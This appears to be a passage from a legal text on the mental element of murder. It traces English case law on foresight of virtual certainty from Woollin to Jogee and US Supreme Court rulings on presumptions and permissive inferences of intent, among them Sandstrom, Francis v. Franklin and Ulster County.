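The House of Lords adopted Lord Lane's approach in *R v Woollin*. The defendant had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son, so the murder charge depended on what he had foreseen. The trial judge first gave the *Nedrick* direction, but after an overnight adjournment he told the jury that it was enough if the defendant had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted the defendant of murder.

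The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. It said that judges had to use the words "virtual certainty" only when the sole evidence of intent was the defendant's admitted actions and their consequences. If there was other evidence, a judge could use a different formula. Lord Steyn objected that the meaning of intention would then depend on what evidence happened to be available. A jury might also reject the other evidence, so a judge could have to give two tests and explain when each applied.

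Lord Steyn restored the stricter "virtual certainty" test and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. The Court of Appeal had thought that the jury would have convicted the father of murder even under that test, but Lord Steyn was not confident of that. Nobody suggested that the father had ill-treated the child before, and a man in a temper can throw a baby without working out how badly it will be hurt.

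A test this strict excludes some people whom many would call murderers. Lord Bridge described a terrorist who plants a bomb in a public building and gives a warning in time for everyone to leave. The terrorist knows that a disposal squad will almost certainly try to defuse it, and the bomb kills a member of the squad. Lord Steyn admitted that this might not be murder under *Nedrick*, because the squad's arrival was virtually certain but a death was not. He was prepared to accept that result, since a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter. That seems right, because a threshold low enough to cover the bomber would also cover many people who took a serious risk and hoped no harm would result, including Lord Bridge's example of a driver who overtakes in a narrow lane with a cyclist coming the other way.

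### Is foresight of a virtual certainty intention, or only evidence of it?

Lord Steyn summarised the direction as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That is a definition, but the direction itself only forbids jurors to find intention unless they are sure that the result was virtually certain and that the defendant knew it. It gives no instruction for when they are sure of both. Lord Steyn made one change to the wording, replacing "infer" with "find". Critics had thought "infer" unclear, and it does suggest that intention is a further fact for jurors to deduce. But "entitled to find" still sounds as though jurors could decline to find intention.

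Suppose the jurors are sure that the tenant above the carnival wanted only the insurance money and that she knew the pot would seriously injure someone. They must find that she intended the injury if Lord Steyn's sentence is a definition, but they may decide either way if her foresight is only evidence of intention.

It is hard to say what her foresight would then be evidence of. It cannot be evidence of her purpose, because the jurors have already concluded that she was not trying to injure anyone. If intention meant purpose alone, they would have to acquit her of murder. The father in *Woollin* could not have been a murderer either, given what the prosecution conceded, and the Lords would have had no reason to discuss how much he foresaw. Intention must therefore include something besides purpose, either foresight of a virtual certainty or an additional ingredient that the courts have not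 identified.

Leaving the jury a choice still has some merit. A mother on a high floor of a burning building might drop her baby to people below, knowing that the fall will almost certainly injure him badly and that the fire will kill him if she does nothing. If they fail to catch him and he dies, then under the definition she intended serious injury, which is sufficient intent for murder, and she would need a separate defence. If foresight is only evidence, the jurors can decline to find that she intended the injury and acquit her.

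Few people would want a different verdict, but this is a poor way of reaching it. Another jury could be sure of the same facts and find that she did intend the injury, and neither jury would have made a mistake of law. The jurors would really be deciding whether she was justified, and it would be better to ask them that openly.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless preferred the evidential reading in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), which PastPaperHero, a revision site for law students, describes as treating *Woollin* as a rule of evidence. The defendants had thrown a student off a bridge into a river, and he could not swim and drowned. The judge had in effect told the jury that knowing death was virtually certain was the same as intending it. The Court of Appeal thought this went too far, but it upheld the murder convictions and observed that the two approaches differed very little once the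 test was virtual certainty. That is probably true in practice, because jurors who are sure that somebody threw a man into a river knowing he would almost certainly drown are unlikely to doubt that his death was intended.

The difference is much larger when the defendant foresaw only a possibility, as in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee stood outside a house, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement to his friend Hirsi, who was inside with a kitchen knife. Hirsi stabbed a man to death. The judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part by encouraging Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause really serious harm.

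The judge was correctly applying a rule for accomplices that the Privy Council had laid down in the 1980s. Under that rule, when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, the companion was also guilty of the second crime if he had foreseen that it might happen and carried on. The UK Supreme Court called it a "striking anomaly" that a man who stabbed someone had to intend death or serious injury to be guilty of murder, while his companion only had to foresee that he might stab someone with that intent.

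It held that the courts had been wrong to treat foresight as intent to assist, when it was only evidence of that intent. If a burglar carries on knowing that a companion might stab the householder, that can be powerful evidence that he was willing to help with the stabbing if it came to that. But he may also have thought the stabbing a remote possibility and dreaded it. The judges connected their decision with section 8, which they saw as ending the common law's tendency to presume that people intended the natural and probable consequences of their acts. They also cited the Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a person does not count as intending to encourage or assist a crime "merely because such encouragement or assistance was a foreseeable consequence of his act".

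Some sentences in *Jogee* are broad enough to support the evidential reading of *Woollin*. The court wrote that foresight "may be good evidence of intention but it is not synonymous with it". It also wrote, more cautiously, that foresight of what might happen is "ordinarily" no more than evidence. But the court was rejecting a rule about foresight of possible consequences. One can accept that foreseeing a possible stabbing is not intending it and still hold that a person intends what he knows is virtually certain to follow from his own act. This definitional reading of *Woollin* remains the clearer account, but the courts have not committed themselves to it.

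Correcting the rule did not automatically clear everyone convicted under it. The Supreme Court said that people who had missed the ordinary deadline for appealing would need exceptional permission and would have to show substantial injustice. It said the mistake, though important in principle, had not necessarily affected the outcome of a particular trial. It dismissed as "hopeless" the argument that Jogee was not even guilty of manslaughter.

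### Directions in use and proposals for reform

In most murder trials, the judge does not direct the jury on virtual certainty. If someone has stabbed or shot another person at close range, the judge normally tells the jury only that the prosecution must prove an intent to kill or cause really serious injury. Lord Steyn let the trial judge decide when a direction on virtual certainty was needed.

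Judges in England and Wales take their standard wording from the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026), a handbook of guidance and draft directions that the college updated in March 2026. The college says it does not mean to be "at all prescriptive", but judges have good reason to stay close to the drafts. The introduction to *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024) quoted a warning that judges who do not use them risk introducing errors into the summing-up, although it also said that the book only summarises the law and that judges should consult the cases.

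According to the same introduction, written directions have become normal, often with a "route to verdict", a list of questions that takes jurors step by step to a verdict. Written questions make it harder to avoid the problem in *Woollin*. Suppose one question is whether the tenant knew that serious injury was virtually certain, and the jurors answer yes. The next step must be either a finding of intent or a question about whether she intended the injury as well. If it is a question, jurors may reasonably wonder what else they are meant to consider.

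Parliament could settle the matter by defining intention, and the Law Commission has proposed definitions more than once. The commission's draft Criminal Code, which Lord Steyn cited with approval, treated a person as intending a result if he was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2006 the commission recommended that a person should be taken to intend a result if he acts in order to bring it about, and that, where a jury needs more help, it "may" find intention if he thought the result virtually certain. The word "may" would have carried the ambiguity of *Woollin* into statute. Parliament enacted neither version.

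The commission's Consultation Paper 177, published in 2005, proposed dividing murder into two degrees. The online file is dated 2026, but the paper is not part of the commission's current review of homicide law. The proposed first-degree offence would have given intent to kill some of the importance the commission had wanted it to have in 1967.

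## Sandstrom v. Montana and the American bar on mandatory presumptions of intent

Parliament ended the conclusive presumption of intent in England by statute, while the US Supreme Court ended it by interpreting the Constitution, in a ruling that bound the courts of every state. The Court heard *Sandstrom v. Montana* in April 1979 and decided it in June, with Justice Brennan writing for all nine justices. They held that a judge may not tell jurors, in words they could take as an order, that the law presumes intent.

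### The earlier decisions

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), prosecutors charged a man with theft for taking abandoned bomb casings from a government bombing range. He denied that he meant to steal, but the trial judge ruled that the necessary intent "is presumed by his own act". This was poor reasoning, because a man who believed that nobody wanted the casings would have taken them too. The Supreme Court objected that a conclusive presumption would remove intent from the offence. It also disapproved of allowing jurors to assume intent from "an isolated fact", which goes further than later decisions that accept permissive inferences.

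*In re Winship* (1970) supplied the constitutional rule. A judge sitting without a jury had found that the evidence showed guilt was more likely than not, but did not remove reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking away anyone's liberty without "due process of law", and the Court read those words as requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime".

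*Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) applied *Winship* to a presumption. A Maine judge had told jurors that malice was an essential element of murder, but that they should presume it if the killing was intentional and unlawful, unless the defendant proved it more likely than not that he had acted in the heat of passion on sudden provocation. The Court unanimously held that Maine could not put this burden on the defendant. The House of Lords had reached a similar result in *Woolmington* forty years earlier.

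Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, the Court upheld a law very close to what it had forbidden in Maine. New York defined second-degree murder as an intentional killing, and let the defendant reduce it to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The Court's rule therefore protects a defendant only on the facts that a state has made elements of the crime, and a legislature can partly avoid it by defining the crime differently.

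In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), companies accused of price-fixing had exchanged information about their prices. The trial judge told jurors that if the exchanges raised or stabilised prices, the parties "are presumed, as a matter of law, to have intended that result." But a manufacturer might telephone a rival only to check whether a customer was lying about a cheaper offer. If such calls became common, they could keep prices up even though nobody made them for that purpose. The Supreme Court said an effect on prices might well support an inference that the companies knew that effect was probable, but that jurors had to be free to consider other evidence before accepting the inference.

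By then the presumption had few defenders in the federal courts. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Sandstrom* that two federal appeals courts had ordered trial judges to stop using it, and that the standard handbook of federal jury instructions called it "clearly erroneous".

### The trial of David Sandstrom

On 22 November 1976 David Sandstrom, who was 18, confessed to killing Annie Jessen. The prosecution charged him with deliberate homicide, which in Montana meant causing a death "purposely or knowingly". A person acted knowingly if he was aware that death was "highly probable", which is a lower standard than the *Model Penal Code*'s.

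Sandstrom's lawyer admitted the killing but denied that his client had acted purposely or knowingly. Relying mainly on two court-appointed mental health experts, he argued that Sandstrom had a personality disorder, made worse by alcohol, and had lacked the necessary state of mind. He did not claim that Sandstrom had been incapable of forming the intent. Victorian judges had often missed this distinction between lacking intent and being unable to form it when defendants pleaded drunkenness.

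The prosecutor asked for an instruction that the law presumes everyone to intend "the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts." Sandstrom's lawyer objected that this would shift the burden of proof and offered to supply federal decisions on the point, including *Mullaney*. "You can give those to the Supreme Court," the judge replied. He gave the instruction, the jury convicted, and Sandstrom received a 100-year sentence.

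The Montana Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It accepted that a state could not use a presumption to shift the burden of proof, but said this presumption had only required Sandstrom to produce "some" evidence that he lacked the intent.

### What a reasonable juror could have understood

Brennan first had to decide which kind of presumption the judge had described. He held that this depended on how "a reasonable juror could have interpreted the instruction". Jurors hear the instruction once or twice before deliberating, and they do not look up how the state's highest court has explained its wording in earlier cases.

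Montana argued that the instruction described a permissive inference, but its lawyer conceded at the hearing that "it's possible" the jurors thought they had to apply the presumption. Brennan pointed out that nobody had told them they had a choice, or that they "might infer" intent. They had heard only that the law presumed it, and a dictionary he consulted defined "presume" as "to suppose to be true without proof".

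Brennan overstated this point, because the trial judge did tell the jurors that purpose and knowledge "may be inferred from acts, conduct and circumstances appearing in evidence." The federal appeals judge Hill later reprinted the instructions in *Curfew Davis v. Ralph Kemp*. But the trial judge did not explain how this instruction fitted with the sentence about what the law presumes, so a juror could still have thought that the presumption decided the matter.

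Montana's other defence was that the presumption shifted only the burden of production. If the jurors had understood it that way, it would have done Sandstrom little harm, because his two experts had already supplied some evidence. Brennan accepted that the Montana Supreme Court had the last word on what the presumption meant in Montana law, but not on how jurors could have understood the instruction. No one had told them that "some" evidence would defeat the presumption, or that it could be defeated at all. Montana's own rules of evidence also said that such a presumption could be overcome only by "a preponderance of evidence", meaning proof that the contrary was more likely than not. If the state's own drafters read the presumption as shifting the burden of persuasion, a juror could easily do the same.

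The jurors could therefore have read the sentence in two unconstitutional ways. If they thought the presumption was conclusive, the experts' evidence would have been irrelevant, as Smith's panic was under Lord Kilmuir's rule in England. If they thought it shifted the burden of persuasion, they would have found against Sandstrom unless the experts convinced them. Either reading relieved Montana of having to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which *Winship* required it to do.

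Brennan thought the instruction was unconstitutional because the Court could not rule out that jurors had misunderstood it. He did not claim that they actually had, and he accepted that some of them might have read the sentence harmlessly.

The judge had also told the jury that the state had to prove purpose or knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. Brennan explained in a footnote that this might not have cleared up any confusion, because a juror could accept that the state had this burden and still believe that the presumption was how the state met it.

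Montana also argued that jurors might have convicted Sandstrom without using the presumption. They could convict if he acted either purposely or knowingly, so if they took "intends" to refer only to purpose, they might have relied on his knowledge instead. Brennan doubted that jurors would read the word so narrowly. Even if they had, a general verdict of guilty did not show whether they had relied on purpose or knowledge, and the presumption would have made purpose easier to find.

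The Court did not decide whether a state could use a presumption that shifted only the burden of production. *Presumptive Intent Jury Instructions After Sandstrom* (1980), a note in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, argued that even this version was doubtful. If the defendant produced no evidence, jurors might think they had to find intent, and the judge would in effect have decided that element for them. The note recommended that judges stop giving such instructions altogether.

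Justice Rehnquist reluctantly agreed with the result. In a short opinion that Chief Justice Burger joined, he said he was "loath" to see the Court examining the wording of instructions from state trials. He doubted that Sandstrom's jurors had listened closely enough to notice the difference lawyers see between "infer" and "presume", but he deferred to his colleagues on this. His doubt is reasonable, but it helps Montana less than it seems to, because some jurors who cannot tell the two words apart may also treat an instruction that they "may infer" intent as an order to find it.

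The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Montana Supreme Court, which decided that the mistake could have affected the verdict and ordered a new trial.

### Telling jurors that the presumption "may be rebutted"

After *Sandstrom*, a state could try to defend its instruction by arguing that its judge had told the jury more than the Montana judge had. The Court considered such an argument in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985).

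Raymond Franklin, a 21-year-old prisoner in Georgia, seized an officer's pistol during a visit to a dentist in January 1979 and escaped with the dentist's assistant as a hostage. He went to a retired carpenter's house, pointed the pistol at the front door and demanded the carpenter's car keys. The carpenter slammed the door. The pistol went off, and the bullet passed through the door and killed him. A second shot went into the ceiling.

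Franklin said he had fired by accident when the door slammed. The timing of the first shot and the direction of the second fitted this account, and he had not hurt anyone else, although several people refused to help him. But he had chosen to point a loaded gun at the door, and he later told the dead man's wife, "I might as well kill you."

The trial judge gave jurors the usual presumption about natural and probable consequences, but added that it "may be rebutted". He then told jurors that the law does not presume "criminal intention", although they could find it from all the circumstances. After about an hour of deliberation, the jurors asked to hear the law on intent and accident again. They convicted Franklin of murder ten minutes after hearing it, and he was sentenced to death the next day.

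The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a federal appeals court's ruling that the murder conviction could not stand. The words "may be rebutted" showed that the presumption was not conclusive, but Brennan, again writing for the majority, thought they made the other unconstitutional reading more natural. Jurors who hear that a presumption may be rebutted can reasonably think that the defendant has to rebut it, and that they must find intent if he fails to persuade them.

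The sentence about "criminal intention" was harder to explain away. Brennan first answered that jurors might have connected it not with the intent to kill but with the absence of provocation or justification, which malice in Georgia also required. Justice Powell, dissenting, called this interpretation strained, and he was surely right. The sentence came in a paragraph about crimes in general, and few people would take "criminal intention" to mean a lack of provocation.

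Brennan's better answer was that if jurors did connect the sentence with intent, they had heard two contradictory instructions, first to presume it and then not to, and the judge never told them which to follow. Brennan conceded that the state would have had a somewhat stronger case if the judge had introduced the second sentence with words such as "this means that", so that it explained the first.

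### The complaint that *Sandstrom* was stretched

Hill made his complaint in another Georgia death-penalty case, where the judge had also told the jury that a person "will not be presumed to act with criminal intention". Hill thought *Sandstrom* was a narrow decision about a single unqualified sentence, and that later courts had "distorted" it. He could not see how a judge who said that criminal intention would not be presumed had allowed the jury to presume it, and he suggested that "sophistry is no great virtue in our work".

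Rehnquist made a more technical version of this objection in his *Franklin* dissent. He argued that *Sandstrom* had struck down the instruction because jurors could have thought it conclusive, and that the discussion of the burden of persuasion was not needed for that result. This is a poor reading of the case, because Brennan had said in *Sandstrom* that the instruction was unconstitutional on "either" interpretation, and the Court had already rejected a burden-shifting presumption in *Mullaney*.

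The dissenters were more persuasive than the majority about how jurors listen. The judge at Franklin's trial told the jury at least four times that the state had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and said "there is no burden on the defendant to prove anything." He also told them not to rely on circumstantial evidence unless it excluded every other reasonable explanation. Rehnquist thought the Court should overturn a conviction only if a juror was at least likely to have misunderstood, and he did not believe that ordinary jurors would follow the majority's chain of reasoning.

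Brennan replied that Rehnquist had been readier to trust jurors' attention in other cases, and that it would be unfair to assume jurors listen carefully only when this helps the state. Rehnquist had insisted that juries do follow instructions that protected a conviction, such as one telling jurors to use a confession against only one of two defendants.

Hill's contrast between the Georgia and Montana trials is also weaker than he thought. He wrote that Sandstrom's judge "made no further reference to the subject", but his own appendix includes the instruction that jurors may infer purpose and knowledge. Both juries therefore heard a correct statement alongside the bad one. The Georgia judge's correction was blunter, so the risk of misunderstanding was probably smaller there, but it remained. Even after hearing that correction, Franklin's jurors had to ask the judge to go over intent and accident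 again. A strict rule also burdens the prosecution very little, because a judge can leave the presumption out and tell jurors to decide intent from all the evidence.

Later courts have used a test somewhat closer to Rehnquist's. In *Libby v. Duval* (1994), a federal appeals court cited the Supreme Court's *Estelle v. McGuire* (1991) and asked whether it was "reasonably likely" that jurors had understood an instruction in an unconstitutional way. This test sounds harder for a defendant to meet than one asking whether a juror "could have" done so. The court still found that the instruction failed, because it thought the jurors had probably understood that they must find malice if a stabbing was "deliberate" and "cruel".

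### When the mistake does not matter

A conviction can stand even if the judge gave the jury an unconstitutional instruction. Under *Chapman v. California* (1967), the prosecution must show beyond reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, meaning that it "did not contribute to the verdict". Some errors, such as denying the defendant a lawyer or trying him before a biased judge, are too basic to excuse in this way. *Sandstrom* left open whether an instruction to presume intent was one of them.

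The justices could not agree on an answer in *Connecticut v. Johnson* (1983). Lindsay Johnson and four other men had abducted and sexually assaulted a woman. Johnson tied her hands and threw her off a bridge into a river, but she survived. The trial judge told jurors that every person is "conclusively presumed to intend the natural and necessary consequences of his act". Connecticut's highest court overturned Johnson's convictions for attempted murder and robbery. It upheld his kidnapping conviction because, on that charge, the judge had said only that jurors could infer intent.

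Justice Blackmun and three other U.S. Supreme Court justices thought that such an error could almost never be harmless if the defendant disputed intent. A judge may not order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence, and they saw a conclusive presumption as an order to find one element proved. Jurors who obeyed it would have no reason to weigh the evidence about what Johnson intended. They might, for example, have ignored the victim's testimony that the men had promised to leave her near a telephone booth with a dime to call home. If the jurors never considered the evidence of intent, an appeal court could not excuse the error by finding that evidence strong.

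Powell and three others disagreed. They pointed out that jurors must consider what a defendant did before they can identify the natural consequences, and that the act alone is sometimes enough to establish his intention. If a man ties up his victim and shoots him repeatedly in the head, no sensible juror needs a presumption to conclude that he meant to kill. Justice Stevens, the ninth vote, thought the case raised no question of federal law. He voted with Blackmun's group only to let the Connecticut judgment stand, and the Court therefore left the main question undecided.

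Powell's view prevailed three years later in *Rose v. Clark* (1986), after Justice White, who had sided with Blackmun in *Johnson*, joined him. Stanley Clark had been convicted of shooting his former girlfriend and another man at point-blank range. The Tennessee judge had told the jury to presume that a killing was malicious unless there was evidence to the contrary. Powell, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that Clark had otherwise received a fair trial, with a lawyer and an impartial jury. The rule in *Sandstrom* exists to prevent the conviction of innocent people, and Powell thought that overturning a plainly correct verdict would not serve that purpose. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide, under *Chapman*, whether the mistake in Clark's trial was harmless.

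Powell was more persuasive about the man who shoots a bound victim, but Blackmun's worry is still serious in less obvious cases. Judges who read the record and feel sure of the defendant's guilt can easily assume that the jury reached its verdict in the same way. In *Yates v. Evatt* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a decision by a state court that had made this kind of mistake.

Dale Yates and Henry Davis robbed a country shop in South Carolina, Yates with a gun and Davis with a knife. Yates shot and wounded the owner, Willie Wood, and ran out with the money. Davis stayed and fought with Wood. Wood's mother grabbed Davis and was fatally stabbed in the struggle. Wood then shot Davis dead. The state prosecuted Yates as an accomplice to the mother's murder and had to prove that Davis had killed her with malice, which the judge equated with an intent to kill. The judge told jurors that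 the law presumed malice from the use of a deadly weapon and from the deliberate doing of an unlawful act.

South Carolina's highest court admitted that both presumptions were unconstitutional but called them harmless. It said the jurors would have found it "unnecessary to rely" on them, since Davis had "lunged" at Mrs Wood and killed her in a "brutal multiple stabbing".

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both the test and the description. Justice Souter explained that a court must first use the judge's instructions to determine what evidence the jurors considered on intent, because jurors who think a presumption is conclusive may consider only the stabbing. The judge had told Yates's jurors to consider all the evidence, so the Court could look at the whole record.

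The court must then weigh that evidence against the presumption. The other evidence must be so overwhelming that the court is sure, beyond reasonable doubt, that the verdict would have been the same without the presumption. It is not enough that the jurors could have found intent without it.

Davis had chased Willie Wood with a knife and jumped on his back, which was good evidence that he meant to kill him. But the judge had not told the jury that an intent to kill one person could count as an intent to kill another, so this evidence could not support the verdict. The only eyewitness said that Mrs Wood had taken hold of Davis and that all three had stumbled around the counter together. Several deliberate wounds would have been much stronger evidence that Davis meant to kill her, but the pathologist had found one, and the state court had no evidence of more. Davis might have stabbed her without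 meaning to, so the presumptions might have made the difference between conviction and acquittal for murder. The Court reversed the conviction.

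## Permissive inferences: how they differ from presumptions and when they are fair

American judges may no longer tell a criminal jury that the law presumes intent, but they may tell jurors they can infer it, and this small difference in wording can change the verdict.

Suppose the flowerpot kills a man. The tenant admits that she knew the street was busy and pushed the pot deliberately, but says that wasps were swarming out of it and she was too frightened to think about the people below. The jurors agree that an ordinary person would have expected a death, so the prosecution has proved the basic fact. Whether they find intent may now depend on how the judge tells them to use that fact.

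| What the jurors think of her story | "You must find intent" | "You must find intent unless she proves otherwise" | "You may find intent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably true | Intent | No intent | No intent |
| Probably false, but they are not sure | Intent | Intent | No intent |
| Certainly false | Intent | Intent | Intent, if the rest of the evidence makes them sure |

The jurors weigh the push, the crowd, the wasps and everything else together only under the third instruction. A story that is probably false can still leave a reasonable doubt, so the second and third instructions lead to different findings in the middle row.

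Jurors told that they "may find" intent must still decide whether she had it, even if they are sure that she invented the wasps. People also lie to hide carelessness, so her lie does not prove intent.

### The guns in the handbag

The Supreme Court's *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979) is the leading U.S. decision on when permissive inferences are fair. It concerned possession of guns, but the same reasoning applies to intent.

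Shortly after noon on 28 March 1973, police stopped a Chevrolet for speeding on the New York Thruway. Three men and a 16-year-old girl, whom the courts called Jane Doe, were in the car. An officer looking through the window saw part of a pistol sticking out of an open handbag at the front, where Doe was sitting. She admitted that the bag was hers. It held two large handguns that together weighed about six pounds loaded. The police had to prise open the boot, where they found a loaded machine gun and more than a pound of heroin.

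The prosecution had to prove that each of the four possessed the weapons. For anyone not holding them, this meant having the ability and intent to control them. A New York statute made the presence of a gun in a car "presumptive evidence of its possession by all persons occupying such automobile". The statute had exceptions, including one for a gun that police found "upon the person" of one occupant.

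The trial judge told jurors that they "may infer" possession by everyone in the car. He also said that the presumption applied only while no "substantial evidence" contradicted it, and that a lack of evidence could rebut it. The jury convicted all four of possessing the handguns and acquitted them of possessing what was in the boot.

The three men challenged their convictions in the federal courts and won twice. The appeals court thought the statute was unconstitutional whatever the facts of their case, because it would also cover a hitchhiker who didn't know about a small pistol under the seat. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four.

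### From "rational connection" to "more likely than not"

The Court had already developed a standard for judging presumptions over several decades. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), it considered a federal statute that treated gun possession by a person convicted of a violent crime as presumptive evidence that the gun had crossed a state or national border. The Court required a "rational connection" between the two facts, based on "common experience". It found none, because a criminal record does not indicate where a person's gun came from, and struck the presumption down.

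Two cases from 1965 concerned men found at illegal stills. In *United States v. Gainey* the Court allowed jurors to infer from a man's presence that he was helping to carry on the business. In *United States v. Romano* it did not allow jurors to infer from presence that a man possessed the still. Someone at a hidden still is probably involved somehow, but he may only be delivering sugar. Gainey's trial judge had also told jurors that presence was one circumstance among others, whereas Romano's told them that it was "sufficient evidence to authorize conviction".

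In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Court set the standard it later applied in *Ulster County*. Customs inspectors in Texas found marijuana in the psychologist Timothy Leary's car as he returned from the Mexican side of the border. He was charged with transporting marijuana knowing it had been illegally imported. By statute, possession was enough to convict him unless he explained it "to the satisfaction of the jury". Leary said he had taken the marijuana from New York to Mexico and back.

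The Court held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless the presumed fact is "more likely than not to flow from" the proved fact. Leary was well educated and had just been in a country that exported marijuana, so he was more likely than most people to know where such drugs came from. But the Court considered everyone who possessed marijuana, decided that most would not know, and reversed his conviction.

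The Supreme Court left open whether a presumption that proves an element of a crime must meet the stricter standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It avoided the question again in *Barnes v. United States* (1973). The jury in that case could infer from a man's unexplained possession of recently stolen property that he knew it was stolen, and the Court thought this inference strong enough to satisfy either standard.

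### Judging the rule or judging the case

Justice Stevens's majority opinion in *Ulster County* made the test depend on whether jurors were free to reject the conclusion. A court must judge a mandatory presumption by its accuracy "in the run of cases", because jurors must follow it even when it is wrong. Other evidence of guilt does not help the prosecution justify the presumption. If the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, the basic fact must be strong enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

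A court judges a permissive inference only on the facts of the trial before it. The inference is unconstitutional if those facts give the jury "no rational way" to make the connection. The three men therefore could not win by arguing that the inference would be unfair to a hypothetical hitchhiker.

The same evidence against the tenant could support a permissive inference but not a mandatory presumption. Before upholding the presumption, a court would have to consider everyone who deliberately pushes a heavy pot off a balcony above a busy street, including children and people in a panic. It could uphold the inference if a jury could rationally find that this tenant intended the death, given that she looked down and waited for a man to pass.

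Stevens in theory allowed a mandatory presumption that is almost never wrong, but *Sandstrom*, decided the same month, left very little room for one. In *Carella v. California* (1989), a state court had upheld mandatory presumptions against a man convicted of grand theft, on the ground that he "never offered testimony" against the presumed facts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, calling that outcome "plainly at odds" with its earlier decisions.

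Stevens thought the inference about the handguns was entirely rational. The guns were too large for the girl's bag, and one was in plain view, within easy reach of the driver and perhaps of the men in the back. A girl of 16 travelling with three adult men was the least likely of the four to be carrying two heavy pistols. Jurors could reasonably think the others had tried to hide the guns in her bag when the police stopped the car. The defence lawyers had not suggested in their closing speeches that the guns were hers alone.

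Stevens also relied on the split verdict. The jurors had heard almost the same instruction about the handguns in the bag and the contents of the boot, but they did not convict the four of possessing the machine gun in the boot, so they evidently felt free to reject the inference. Chief Justice Burger, who joined his opinion, thought the verdict was "rather obviously a compromise". On either explanation, the jurors did not treat the presumption as mandatory. But the verdict does not show how much the judge's words influenced their decision about the handguns.

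Justice Powell dissented, joined by Brennan, Stewart and Marshall. He agreed that the jury could reasonably have found possession from all the evidence, but objected that the judge had allowed jurors to infer it merely from each man's presence in the car. In his view, people who accept a lift do not usually know what is in the car, let alone control it, so presence does not make possession more likely than not. He wrote that the majority had upheld a presumption that it made "no effort to defend in isolation".

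Powell feared that the jurors might have disbelieved the evidence about where the guns were and convicted on presence alone. Stevens replied that jurors who disbelieved that evidence would have had no evidence that the guns were in the car at all. That is a good answer about disbelief, but Powell's objection doesn't depend on the jurors disbelieving anything. A juror could have believed every witness and still not considered who could reach the bag, because the judge had apparently said that presence was enough.

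It is also doubtful that the instruction was purely permissive. The judge said "may infer", but a presumption that lasts until "substantial evidence" contradicts it sounds as if it binds the jury until then. If the Court had applied the test it used two weeks later in *Sandstrom*, it might well have found that some jurors could think the inference was mandatory.

Powell found no earlier decision that treated the distinction between mandatory and permissive presumptions as important. Schmolesky's *The Supreme Court Lends an Ear but Turns Its Face* surveys the cases from *Tot* to *Barnes* under the heading "Allen's Revisionist History". That heading is a little harsh, since the outcomes in *Gainey* and *Romano* did depend partly on what the judges had told the juries. Jacobson's *Mandatory and Permissive Presumptions in Criminal Cases* (1988) argued that the distinction had caused much confusion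 and served no practical purpose. Jacobson is right about the confusion, because one judge's instruction can contain elements of both. But the distinction does have a practical purpose, because a juror who thinks the tenant's story is probably false but might be true should reach different findings under the two kinds of instruction.

### How can "more likely than not" be enough?

The men in *Ulster County* argued that an inference must meet the criminal standard of proof. It seems odd to let jurors find guilt beyond reasonable doubt with the help of an inference that may be only slightly more likely than not to be right.

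Stevens answered that the prosecution may combine the inference with all its other evidence, and that no single piece has to prove guilt by itself. In the earlier flowerpot figures, the tenant's pause alone left plenty of doubt, but little remained once jurors also knew about her threat. Jurors would be making a serious mistake if they convicted on the pause alone, but they would also be wrong to ignore it.

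This answer works only if the jurors combine the inference with other evidence. Stevens said that "more likely than not" was sufficient if it was "clear" that the presumption was not the sole basis for a finding of guilt, but he did not say to whom it had to be clear. Appeal judges can see the other evidence in the record, but Powell pointed out that nobody had told these jurors that presence was not enough. A judge could solve the problem by telling jurors that. Otherwise, the inference ought to be strong enough to support a conviction by itself, as the Court thought it was in *Barnes*.

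In another way, the standard is surprisingly strict. Courts routinely admit evidence such as a shoe print that one person in ten could have left, which is useful against a suspect but falls far short of making him more likely than not to be the culprit. The standard in *Leary* therefore makes more sense as a limit on which inferences a judge may recommend. Powell understood it this way, and thought that an inference recommended to jurors should reflect what we know from "history, common sense, and experience" about how events are connected.

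Whether the inference of intent meets the standard depends on what "intend" means. Suppose that, of every 100 people who deliberately push a flowerpot into a carnival crowd, 95 know that they will hit somebody but only 10 are trying to. The inference is right 95 times in 100 if intent includes such knowledge, but only 10 times in 100 if intent means purpose. In the second case, the prosecution needs other evidence to make the inference rational.

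### What federal judges tell juries now

No federal rule of evidence governs presumptions in criminal trials. *Criminal Presumptions*, a section of an evidence treatise, explains that the Supreme Court proposed one but Congress did not enact it. Judges rely on earlier decisions and on model instructions, which committees write for many of the federal circuits, the regions that divide the appeals courts.

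The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, last revised in 2021, gives a strong form of the inference for use in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The judge tells jurors that they may, but need not, find that the defendant "knew and intended the natural and probable consequences" of acts he knowingly did. They may do so if an ordinary person in his situation would have realised that those consequences would follow. The circuit's committee warns judges not to suggest that there is a presumption, even a rebuttable one.

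This wording clearly doesn't require jurors to infer intent, but it moves in a single sentence from what an ordinary person would realise to what the defendant intended. It also refers to "probable" consequences, although the committee elsewhere defines intent to include knowing that a result is "practically certain". A defendant who foresees a death as merely probable does not know that it is practically certain.

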